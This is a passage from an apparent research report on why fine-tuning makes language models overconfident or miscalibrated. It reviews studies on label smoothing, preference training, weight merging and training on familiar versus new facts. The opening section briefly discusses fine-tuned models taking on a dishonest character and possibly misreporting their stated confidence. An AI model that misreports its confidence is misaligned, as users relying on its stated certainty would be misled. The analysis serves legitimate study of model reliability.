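The experiments above scored whether answers were false, dishonest or harmful, but did not ask the models for probabilities and compare these with how often they were right. If the new character states falsehoods with the same assurance as truths, the disposition view predicts fairly definitely that the model will become overconfident. For example, if fine-tuning made a calibrated model give false answers to a third of the questions it used to get right at high confidence, its accuracy on those questions would fall while its stated confidence stayed high.

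| Stated confidence | Answers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 12 |

Mean stated confidence stays at 66% while accuracy falls from 66% to 48%, so overconfidence rises from 0 to 18 points. AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.64 because the model gives its new errors the same 90% confidence as its most reliable answers. This pattern would distinguish the disposition view from a uniform rise in confidence, which would leave AUC unchanged, and from a habit of answering, which should add errors among questions the model can't answer. For the employee with the lease, it would be the worst of these outcomes, since the answers stated most confidently would lose the most reliability.

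The view is also consistent with a model giving wrong answers but reporting low confidence in them. If a model's stated confidence depends on what it still represents as true, it might answer "Madrid" and then say 5% when asked how likely that is to be correct. Its accuracy would fall just as far, but a user who asked would be warned. Which outcome occurs depends on whether the new character also misreports its confidence, and the evidence on personas doesn't settle that.

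One result seems to favor the worse outcome. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tracked eight traits as directions in the model's activations. The three that rose most were "overconfidence," dishonesty and Machiavellianism. The rise was larger when the training answers were more wrong. The instructions for writing those answers banned hedging at every level of wrongness and in the correct controls, so the ban doesn't explain this pattern.

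However, a direction in a model's activations does not measure calibration. When an untuned model merely processed the training answers, the same reading also rose with how wrong they were. A statement that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico may register as overconfident because it is absurd, even though it is worded no more confidently than a correct answer. In that case, the reading would reflect a fall in accuracy and give little information about confidence.

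The models from this study would make a good test, because their training answers differ in how wrong they are but were all written under the same ban on hedging. An experimenter could ask each model questions on a subject far from its training and have it state the probability that each answer is right, then do the same with the controls trained on correct answers. The most useful questions would be those where a model writes a false answer but still favors the true one in a multiple-choice list. A stated probability of 90% for those false answers would mean that the change of character extends to the model's uncertainty reports, while 5% would mean that it affects only the answers.

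## The view that fine-tuning raises confidence everywhere

The fourth explanation starts from the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training answers. On this view, the extra confidence spreads to questions the training never touched. For example, an employee who asks about a lease gets the same answer as before, but the model reports 90% confidence instead of 75%, even though such answers are right only as often as before. Training on harmless examples should have the same effect, because the cause is the training method rather than new facts, missing abstentions or bad examples in the training data.

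### Why base models are often calibrated

Base models tend to be well calibrated even though their developers don't train them for it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. Suppose that on a large group of questions a model gives its favorite answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its training loss just by being less sure. Counting only whether the favorite answer is right, the average loss at probability p is

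loss = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 0.673 at p = 0.6. To make this correction, the model multiplies the probability of every wording of its favorite answer by about 0.64 and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1 again. Pre-training lowers the loss over a vast amount of text, so it should already have found such an easy improvement.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument, that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its loss on them. They conjecture that pre-training finds these corrections, and support this with partial proofs and experiments. To measure consistency-based confidence, they took 50 answers to each question and grouped the answers by meaning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters.

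To make the correction, the model must also have some estimate of its answer before it writes the first word. A model that reasons step by step through a math problem usually lacks this estimate at the start. Base models were indeed poorly calibrated when they reasoned this way, and were mostly underconfident.

### What fine-tuning removes from the argument

The theorem applies to one set of questions at a time. During pre-training, overconfidence about law raises the loss because the training text includes law. During fine-tuning on a company's code, the loss depends only on predictions about code. Correcting overconfidence about leases would no longer lower the loss, so fine-tuning doesn't favor the correction. This part of the argument explains why calibration on other subjects may drift, but not why confidence should rise.

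Training must also stop before the loss on unseen text starts to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that many image classifiers are overconfident because their developers watch accuracy and keep training after that point. Several passes over a few thousand examples can easily make a language model overconfident too.

The argument holds up well when the fine-tuning data match the test. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks, including yes-or-no questions about whether its own answers were correct, and tested it on the same seven. Its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. This shows that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can calibrate a model on the tasks it covers, but the experiment didn't test it on any others.

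### How training keeps raising a probability that is high enough

The upward push comes from the loss, −log p for the training token. As in the associative memory, its slope with respect to the score of token k is

slope = p_k − t_k

where the target t_k is 1 for the training token and 0 for every other. The slope on the training token reaches zero only at p = 1, which no finite score can produce.

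| Probability of the right token | Loss | Slope on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.01 |

The model already ranks the right token first in both rows, so accuracy cannot improve. The loss is still 22 times lower in the second row, and training keeps moving the model towards that value.

The same loss can calibrate a model in pre-training because similar contexts recur with different continuations. If 80 of 100 similar contexts continue with one token and 20 with another, the average slope on the first token is p − 0.8, where p is the model's probability for that token, so training stops raising p at 80%. In a small fine-tuning set, each question has one answer, and the same pair is repeated in every epoch. If the model can memorize the pair, training keeps raising the answer's probability past 80% toward 100%.

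For the confidence to spread beyond the training examples, the model must raise it through something that other questions share. For example, it could multiply all its scores by a constant. With two possible answers, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 1.39 between their scores, and 0.99 to a gap of 4.60, so multiplying every score by 3.3 would raise 0.8 to 0.99. On an unrelated two-answer question, the same change would raise the probability of the model's top answer from 60% to 79%. The order of the answers would stay the same, so accuracy would not change.

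But a model could also memorize each training answer separately and leave everything else unchanged, in which case its confidence would not rise in other domains. The derivation doesn't show which of these happens.

Multiplying the scores always raises the probability of the favorite answer, but it doesn't always raise a model's confidence that an answer is correct. When the model judges an answer and "no" is already likely, the same change pushes that "no" towards certainty. Xie and colleagues found judgments near both extremes in Qwen3-4B-Instruct before their own training, when only about 6% of its judgments on trivia questions fell between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 82% after SFT. With so few judgments in between, a user of the original model would get little help from choosing a stricter threshold.

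### Changing the target

If the unreachable target causes the problem, a reachable one should reduce it. Label smoothing provides one by moving a small share β of the target onto all K possible tokens equally:

t_k = (1 − β) × (1 for the training token, otherwise 0) + β / K

With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the target for the training token is almost exactly 0.9. At p = 0.8, the slope is −0.1, so training still raises the probability, but half as strongly as before. At p = 0.99, the slope is +0.09, so training lowers the probability.

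Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, instruction-tuned several open models with and without label smoothing and tested them on MMLU. Smoothing reduced calibration error and had almost no effect on accuracy. It helped Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters less than it helped one with 8 billion. Huang et al. attribute this to a limit on how concentrated the predictions of a small model with a large vocabulary can become.

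The success of the treatment supports the sharpening account but doesn't prove it. Smoothing trains a model to be less sure in general, so it could offset overconfidence that has some other cause.

### From base model to assistant

The largest measured rises in confidence come from comparisons between base models and the assistants that developers make from them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six such pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. It tests each assistant with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. The table gives averages over the six pairs.

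| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE, option probabilities | ECE, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Assistant, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Assistant, chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The paper reports these changes as percentages (accuracy up 3.7%, ECE up 13.1%, and ECE up another 2.74% from the template), but they are differences in percentage points. The 13.1-point increase from instruction tuning tripled the ECE.

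That first ECE uses the probabilities of all four options, A to D, not just the one the model chose. One option in four is correct, and the four probabilities add up to about 1, so average confidence and average accuracy both stay near 25%. A higher ECE must therefore mean that the individual probabilities became too extreme, as the sharpening account predicts. For the stated percentages, the model rated each option separately, and even the base models did this badly.

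The template's effect was less consistent than the averages suggest. Across three ways of asking for confidence, the template lowered ECE in 6 of 18 comparisons. A more direct experiment presented the same answer as either the assistant's or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's. Only the apparent speaker had changed, so this part of the overconfidence depends on the form of the conversation, and a developer can reduce it without retraining. Narrow fine-tuning in chat format might strengthen the same bias, because the training treats every assistant reply as correct.

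Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found even larger changes on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam. ECE for Gemma-3-12B rose from 0.02 in the base model to 0.53 in the assistant. Accuracy fell only from 42.4% to 39.8%, so nearly all the change was in confidence. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the base model's mean confidence was between 40% and 45%. The assistant's was about 93% if it was overconfident in every bin. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% in the assistants. These confidences probably come from the probabilities of the answer options, since Hu and colleagues call them "prediction confidence" and do not describe asking the models for a number.

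They then reversed much of the change by merging, which mixes the weights of the two models:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × assistant weights

For Llama-3.1-8B on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, moving the assistant's weights a tenth of the way back to the base model in a straight line cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.198 to 0.074, while accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 50.7% for the assistant. The paper's main method follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead. The added confidence and the added skill thus seem largely separable, which is consistent with fine-tuning shifting confidence generally while leaving knowledge intact.

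### Preference training may cause much of the rise

SFT is usually only one of several stages in training an assistant. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after both SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The SFT version's calibration was fairly close to the base model's, while the DPO version's was much worse.

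Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, the model should favor it to about the same degree, but preference training pushes it further. The DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β × log(r_preferred / r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and r is an answer's probability under the model divided by its probability before this training. The slope with respect to m is σ(m) − 1, which is again p minus the target and never reaches zero. Each pair has only one label, so the loss does not account for the 30% who disagreed.

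Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The preference-trained models they tested had an expected calibration error of 14 to 20 points. Further fine-tuning on questions from the test domain, meant to restore calibration, reduced the error to between 2 and 7 points.

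Reinforcement learning creates a similar incentive. If answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that chooses A with probability p averages 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) points, which is highest at p = 1. Xie and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning or DPO, the model's confidence remained much worse calibrated than after SFT on the same data.

In an earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Xu and colleagues found nearly the opposite: SFT damaged the calibration of LLaMA-7B, and reinforcement learning from human feedback added no significant harm. However, they used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, which may have kept that stage from changing the model much.

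Zhu and colleagues' SFT results became an early guide to what makes the damage worse. Training for more epochs did more harm, and LoRA did less harm than full fine-tuning. Alpaca, a set of instructions written by a language model, did more harm than an equally large sample of OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to Alpaca's lower diversity, but the two sets also differ in who wrote them. *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports that the quality of a confidence score can change considerably from one epoch to the next, so the effect of training length is not always smooth.

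The comparisons between base models and released assistants therefore can't show how much SFT contributes. The useful experiments for measuring this fine-tune a base model and do no further training.

### Languages missing from the training data

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on instruction data from high-resource languages. They then tested the models on translated exam questions to measure the effect on confidence and how far it spreads. One test, GlobalMMLU, covers 42 languages. They measured confidence using the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options.

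| Model and tuning data | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% → 37.2% | 0.051 → 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu3 | 32.6% → 35.9% | 0.051 → 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% → 37.2% | 0.041 → 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu3 | 35.4% → 39.1% | 0.041 → 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% → 43.9% | 0.023 → 0.071 | 0.032 |
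| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu3 | 43.1% → 44.0% | 0.023 → 0.073 | 0.038 |

The strongest evidence comes from Yoruba, a West African language that does not appear in the tuning data. After fine-tuning, confidence on the Yoruba questions rose but accuracy stayed the same. This would be expected if fine-tuning raises confidence everywhere, and the other explanations don't easily account for it. If the models had lost facts, their accuracy would have fallen, and they had no option to abstain. The tuning data also consisted of ordinary helpful answers, which would not have encouraged a careless or deceptive character.

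Label smoothing removed most of the added error, although Huang and colleagues applied it only to the tuning data, which contained no Yoruba. Changing the training target in one set of languages thus affected confidence in another, which is good evidence that the sharpening spreads through something the languages share.

However, the Yoruba questions differ from the training data only in language. The exam covers the same subjects in the same multiple-choice format in every language, and general instruction data touch on many of those subjects. Even if fine-tuning in English raises a model's confidence about biology in Yoruba, fine-tuning on code might not raise its confidence about contract law.

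The effect was also modest in the two larger models, whose ECE rose by 1 to 5 points, compared with an average of 13 points across the six pairs of released models and 51 points for Gemma-3-12B. The difference fits the idea that later stages of training cause much of the rise, though the tests were not identical.

The effect also did not appear everywhere. On MMLU-ProX, a second test that covers 29 languages, ECE for Mistral-7B fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 after fine-tuning on either dataset. Llama-3.1-8B spread its probability more evenly over the options than before, the reverse of sharpening, though its ECE rose slightly.

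### Fewer independent features

Besides the push from the loss, there may be a reason why fine-tuning harms calibration on unfamiliar inputs in particular. In their paper on label smoothing, Huang and colleagues use a bound from earlier work on how well a model performs on data unlike its training data:

error on new data ≤ error on tuning data + d / σ_min + other terms

The model represents each input with d features, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix on the tuning data, after scaling each feature to the same variance. When features overlap, σ_min is small and the bound is looser. For two features with a correlation of 0.2, σ_min is 0.8 and the bound's second term is 2.5. If the correlation rises to 0.9, σ_min falls to 0.1 and the term rises to 20. Other studies have found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, so the bound suggests that calibration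 on new data may get worse.

The bound is too loose to be useful as a guarantee. The error on the left is a squared distance between two probability vectors, so it can't exceed 2. But scaled features can't have a σ_min above 1, so the second term is at least d, which is in the thousands for a language model. The bound also assumes that each feature has the same distribution in the old and new data, which is doubtful for a new language. And it covers errors in both directions, so it gives no reason to expect overconfidence rather than underconfidence. Lower feature diversity may still contribute to the damage, but the evidence for that has to come from measurements.

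### What broad training can show about narrow training

The main objection to this view is that instruction tuning changes how a model behaves in nearly every conversation, while fine-tuning on a company's own code changes much less. Confidence might rise everywhere after instruction tuning because the training covered nearly everything.

The instruction-tuning results show that SFT alone can raise confidence on some inputs unlike its examples without raising accuracy. They don't show how large the effect of narrow training would be. It could be smaller, because code examples might sharpen only the model's predictions about code. It could also be larger, because a small, uniform dataset is easier to memorize and, if Zhu and colleagues are right about diversity, narrow data should do more harm than a varied set of instructions. Overlap between fine-tuning and pre-training data may matter too,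 since *BaseCal* (2026) lists it among the proposed causes of overconfidence.

Another difference is that instruction tuning starts from a calibrated base model, while narrow fine-tuning usually starts from an assistant whose confidence has already risen. If Gemma-3-12B's confidence averages about 93% on MMLU-Pro, further training can raise it by at most 7 points. Stated confidence is often close to its limit as well. Michael and colleagues, for example, found an average of 88%. A company might therefore find that fine-tuning on code hardly changes its model's confidence and conclude that calibration is safe, even though the model was already overconfident and would still give the employee with the lease numbers that are too high.

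This also makes the size of the rise a poor test of the view. A better test would use questions the assistant was initially unsure about, because its confidence can still rise on those.

### A test with narrow training

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, study a case closer to this report's question. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 4,000 question-and-answer pairs concerning 200 invented authors. They then had it answer TruthfulQA questions and state its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The changes below are relative to the model before this training, and one point on the Brier score is 0.01.

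| Training method | Accuracy on the invented authors | TruthfulQA accuracy (points) | Brier score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 82.5% | −19.9 | +17.5 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +9.1 |

The Brier score rose by 14.7 points on questions unrelated to the invented authors, which is a large loss of reliability, but most of the rise may come from the fall in accuracy. If an answer changes from right to wrong while the stated confidence stays at p, its squared error rises from (1 − p)² to p², an increase of 2p − 1. At a confidence of 95%, losing 13.9 points of accuracy would therefore raise the Brier score by 12.5 points even if no stated confidence changed.

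FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, gives a clearer result. It sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the current loss, so the model takes smaller steps on material it predicts poorly. With FINCH, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by only 2.6 points, but the Brier score rose by 9.1. If the only change had been that some right answers became wrong, the Brier score could have risen by at most 2.6 points. So either the stated confidences changed, or many answers switched between right and wrong in ways that made the model's confidence less informative.

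The sharpening account suggests why FINCH might protect accuracy better than calibration. As the probability of a training token rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the loss falls by a factor of 22, and FINCH raises the learning rate by a factor of 4.7, unless it reaches a cap. FINCH therefore takes its largest steps late in training, when the model already gives the right token and further training mostly makes it more certain.

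Two of the other results conflict with the work on instruction tuning. LoRA did not protect calibration in Prashant and colleagues' experiments, although it did in Zhu and colleagues'. Averaging the weights made calibration worse, whereas Hu and colleagues found that merging helped considerably. One possible reason is that Prashant and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best accuracy on the new facts. For weight averaging, that would favor a model trained so heavily that it still answered correctly about the invented authors after its weights were moved halfway back to the original.

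These results show that narrow training can make stated confidence less reliable on unrelated subjects, but they don't show that the model became more confident, so they are weak support for a general rise in confidence. A Brier score gets worse with underconfidence as well as overconfidence, and the accuracy figures seem to come from a separate version of the test without the request for a confidence score. The tuned model also followed instructions less well and wrote much shorter replies, so some of its stated confidences may mean little. TruthfulQA is also an awkward choice for testing the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude it from their predictions because its questions target common misconceptions, so even a base model could be miscalibrated on it.

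## Does familiar or new training material do more harm?

Research seems to conflict on whether a company should fine-tune a model on familiar or new material. Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. found that a model loses old facts as it learns new ones, which is a reason to train on familiar material. Wang, Shi et al. (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, concluded that familiar material makes a model overconfident, while new knowledge improves its calibration. The findings conflict partly because the first two teams counted lost answers, while the third compared confidence with accuracy.

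### Familiar examples and rising confidence

Wang and colleagues sorted training questions with SLiCK and kept only those the model always got right ("known") or never did ("unknown").

They built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of four-option elementary science questions. The share of questions the model already knew ranged from none to all. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each set and measured its token-probability confidence on OpenBookQA and two other sets, one of school science and one of math problems. Calibration got worse on all three as the share of known questions rose, and it was already somewhat worse when a fifth of the questions were known. Accuracy showed no regular pattern. The calibration result also held for other training data, for three other models, and for both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

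With known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept climbing, whereas with unknown questions the two rose together. Training on known questions also made confidence less useful for picking out errors. By step 600, the model trained on them had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the one trained on unknown questions, and its average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers.

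This fits the argument that the training loss keeps raising an answer's probability after the model already gets it right. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, report the same pattern in image classifiers and in language models answering multiple-choice questions. Early versions of a model were better calibrated, and later training added little accuracy but a lot of calibration error. To reduce that error, they penalize the model for departing from its early predictions. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation uses an early copy of the model in much the same way to protect old facts, so one method might reduce both calibration error and damage to old facts.

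However, "unknown" is an odd label for four-option questions that a model never answers correctly. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, so the model must consistently choose a wrong option. Training on such questions corrects firm mistakes, and that alone could make a model less confident. Learning the name of a company's new product might not have the same benefit, because it doesn't contradict anything the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with medical exam questions after removing the options, but a model can make firm mistakes about medicine too.

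Deleting familiar examples is not enough to fix calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known questions, calibration improved on one science set but got worse on OpenBookQA.

### A treatment aimed at familiar examples

Wang and colleagues instead kept the familiar examples and restrained the model's confidence on them. Their method, CogCalib, uses this loss for each training example:

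loss = −log p + I × α × calibration penalty

Here p is the probability of the training answer and α sets the strength of the penalty. I is 1 if the example counts as known, meaning the model's current loss on it is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The penalty discourages very concentrated predictions, for instance through label smoothing. The method resets the threshold during training because the model keeps learning.

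Tests of CogCalib covered seven tasks, five with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions and two with free-text answers, using Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of up to 13 billion parameters. For Llama3-8B, CogCalib reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 57% on average compared with standard fine-tuning, with little or no loss of accuracy.

The benefit extended to subjects far from the training data. The table shows results for Llama3-8B with the version of CogCalib that penalizes predictions concentrated on few tokens (low entropy). HotpotQA contains general factual questions, and MedMCQA contains medical questions.

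| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, standard tuning | ECE, standard tuning | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 0.112 | 0.073 |
| OpenBookQA | History | 77.6% | 0.192 | 0.063 |
| OpenBookQA | Psychology | 73.5% | 0.234 | 0.095 |
| HotpotQA | Health | 68.7% | 0.200 | 0.066 |
| HotpotQA | Law | 52.3% | 0.288 | 0.149 |
| MedMCQA | Law | 48.2% | 0.226 | 0.170 |

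The law results are closest to the case of the employee with the lease. After standard training on HotpotQA, the model got about half the law questions right, but its mean confidence could have been as high as 81%. CogCalib roughly halved the expected calibration error to 0.15, which is still large.

A penalty applied only to familiar science questions improved calibration on history, which is good evidence that training on familiar examples can affect confidence in unrelated subjects. But these results don't include the untuned model, and the assistants Wang and colleagues started from may already have been overconfident about law, so we can't tell how much of the 0.288 came from fine-tuning. The penalty could also have offset overconfidence that existed before fine-tuning.

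The out-of-domain figures for Mistral-7B can't answer the question either, because they appear to be a copying error. They are identical to those for Llama2-13B and match only that model's in-domain results.

Wang and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one constant, chosen to suit the trained task. If fine-tuning had multiplied every score by a constant, this should have repaired calibration in every domain. In a model trained on OpenBookQA, it lowered ECE on history only from 0.192 to 0.174. It did little better on OpenBookQA itself, so the overconfidence probably doesn't come from multiplying every score by the same amount.

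### What new facts do to old ones

Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers with 44 million parameters on invented biographies of 64,000 people to study how knowledge and overconfidence develop together. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was, then made no progress for a while before they began to learn facts about individuals.

To measure overconfidence, Zucchet and colleagues compared a model's loss on people absent from its training data with the loss of an ideal guesser that used only how common each attribute value was. Suppose an attribute has 100 equally common values. The guesser assigns each a probability of 1% and has a loss of ln 100, or 4.61. A model that puts 90% on one value with no basis, and spreads the rest evenly, has an average loss of 6.83. A loss above the guesser's therefore indicates overconfidence.

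As soon as the models started to learn about individuals, their loss on unseen people rose above this level. They were still less confident about unseen people than about people they had learned about, so low confidence could have been used to detect some of the invented answers.

In this experiment, the model became overconfident as it learned new facts, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. But Zucchet and colleagues asked about people the model could know nothing about, while Wang and colleagues used exam questions it could often answer. Training on new facts might make the model's confidence more accurate on the exam questions but not on questions about unknown people, where a user most needs the model to answer "I don't know".

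Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within about a hundred steps, long before it had learned much about the new ones, and more new people made the collapse worse. Replay, which mixes the original biographies back into the training data, helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. When they fine-tuned on people who had appeared only rarely in pre-training, performance did not collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

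They attribute the damage to the feed-forward layers, because attention patterns hardly changed and a small network without attention showed the same collapse. This differs from Dang and colleagues' finding that a Qwen model's attention to people's names fell as the share of unknown people rose. The models and training data were very different, so both findings may be right.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, made a similar comparison with models of ordinary size. They grouped facts by how often the untuned model completed them correctly, then trained on 1,920 facts about locations from one group at a time. The table shows LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on 14 other topics.

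| Training facts (share of correct completions before tuning) | Well-known facts | Little-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.3% | 15.9% |
| 25–50% | 87.9% | 25.0% |
| Over 75% | 88.4% | 17.7% |

The model's accuracy on well-known facts fell most when it was trained on new facts. The difference between the top and bottom rows was 8 points, compared with 10 on the trained topics, so the damage was only slightly smaller on other topics. Training on the most familiar facts preserved little-known ones poorly, however, and Ye and colleagues got the best overall accuracy by training on facts the model knew moderately well. They did not measure confidence.

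Prashant and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect more damage from new material. For one training step with learning rate η and current training loss L, they prove that

rise in loss on old tasks ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. A new fact might have a loss of 4 and a familiar one a loss of 0.04, which makes the first term ten times larger for the new fact. This is only an upper limit, and it doesn't depend on the subject of the old task, so it can't show whether law or geography will suffer.

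Their own TruthfulQA results are a reason not to rely on new material for good calibration, since the training facts were all about invented authors. Qwen3-4B also lost 19.6 points on MMLU, while Llama-3-8B lost only 3.6. However, they had no comparison model trained on familiar facts, which might have done worse.

### How both findings can hold

Familiar training material can do more harm to a model's reported confidence, while new material does more harm to its accuracy. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. They describe one model's answers to 100 questions on a subject unrelated to its fine-tuning.

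| Training material | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Familiar | 70% | 87% | 17 points |
| New | 60% | 64% | 4 points |

Fine-tuning on familiar material raises the model's confidence by 12 points without changing its answers. After fine-tuning on new material, the model gets ten fewer answers right, but its confidence falls by 11 points, so it is slightly less overconfident than before. Familiar material is therefore worse for calibration but better for accuracy.

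An employee who acts on every answer does better with the model trained on familiar material, which makes 30 errors instead of 40. An employee who checks only low-confidence answers may do better with the model trained on new material, since it gives more warning of its errors.

The 64% is the least certain number in the table. Confidence in a damaged fact did fall in the associative memory, but that confidence was a token probability, which may differ from the confidence a user sees. If the confidence a user sees stayed at 75% after training on new material, overconfidence would rise to 15 points, nearly as much as with familiar material. The model would still make ten more errors, so new material would be worse for most users.

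### Models specialized for real fields

In practice, training data usually mixes familiar and new material. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared seven models specialized for science with the general models they were built from. Each model wrote a paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts and then listed supporting references. The benchmark, SciFactCheck, scores whether sources support the claims, how certain the wording is and whether the references exist.

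Overall, the science models did worse on claims and references. Their wording was slightly more assertive (a median of 4.87 versus 4.84 on a six-point scale), but their typical token probability was lower (about 86% versus 88%). Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the science models are less confident internally but sound more certain.

The individual model pairs don't support this conclusion well. Token probability fell in the four pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in the three larger pairs. Wording became more assertive in four pairs, but token probability also fell in only two of those. The evidence on false claims is also weak, because the checker used for all the models agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance (κ = 0.05). The fall in valid references is more convincing, because it appeared in all seven pairs and manual checks confirmed 90% of the reference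 scorer's decisions.

SciFactCheck covers engineering, philosophy, and the life, physical and social sciences, but not everyday subjects. Philosophy is probably the furthest from the models' training data. The training was also broad, since one family of models had learned from 170 million scientific papers. The study did not separate familiar from new material, so it can't show which caused the decline.

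In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library, which is closer to what a company might do. They then tested it on 39 function and parameter names from the training data. They judged that a reader could guess the purpose of 23 of them from the name alone, as with "cancel_job". The other 16 were more obscure, such as "test_cache".

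| Test | Guessable names | Obscure names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
| Name the function for a given task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick it out from similar names | 1 of 9 | not tested |

The model recalled none of the obscure names, but only three reached that test because Porwal and colleagues dropped every name that failed an earlier test. The better evidence is that the model could describe only 3 of the 16 names. It seems to have worked out the guessable functions from ordinary English and learned little about the rest.

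This result suggests that a short fine-tune on company documents may teach few new facts. If so, it might do little damage to facts the model had already learned, but Porwal and colleagues did not test this. All their questions were about the software or similar products. They did not measure confidence or the untuned model's performance, and they did not count abstentions separately from other wrong answers.

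### An experiment to decide the matter

To settle whether familiar or new material does more harm, experimenters would first test one assistant on questions about tenancy law, some of them about invented statutes. Before fine-tuning, they would record its accuracy, how often it abstains, its token probabilities and the confidence it states in words or digits. They would then fine-tune separate copies on three equally large sets of short questions with free-text answers. The first set would cover facts the assistant always gets right, the second facts about invented products, and the third true facts that contradict its original answers. The third set is needed to separate the effect of learning something new from the effect of correcting a mistake.

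A model learns familiar material much faster than new material, so the experimenters should compare the copies trained on each twice, once after the same number of steps and once after each copy has learned the same share of its training set. They should repeat both comparisons over several random seeds.

Both sides would be right if training on the familiar facts raised the model's confidence about tenancy law without changing its accuracy, and training on the invented ones lowered both. If the invented facts lowered accuracy and token probabilities but left stated confidence unchanged, new material would be worse for the employee than the model's token-based calibration suggests. If only the contradicting facts improved calibration, a company could not expect the same benefit from documents full of new product names. If none of the sets changed the answers about tenancy law, the choice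 between familiar and new material would matter only for subjects close to the training data.

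## Do the different measures of confidence move together?

The experiments on familiar and new training material measured token probabilities, which the employee with the lease never sees. Suppose a fine-tune raises the model's confidence about leases, as measured by token probabilities, from 75% to 87%, while its accuracy stays at 70%. The model might now state 87% too, or it might still state 75%, in which case the employee is no worse off than before. Measuring only token probabilities can't distinguish these two cases.

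### How the numbers can separate

For one-word answers, token probabilities and agreement between samples are closely tied. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, about 70% of its samples at a temperature of 1 will be "yes". Many researchers sample at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so about 84% of the samples are "yes". If fine-tuning raises the probability of "yes" from 70% to 80%, agreement at that lower temperature also rises, from about 84% to 94%.

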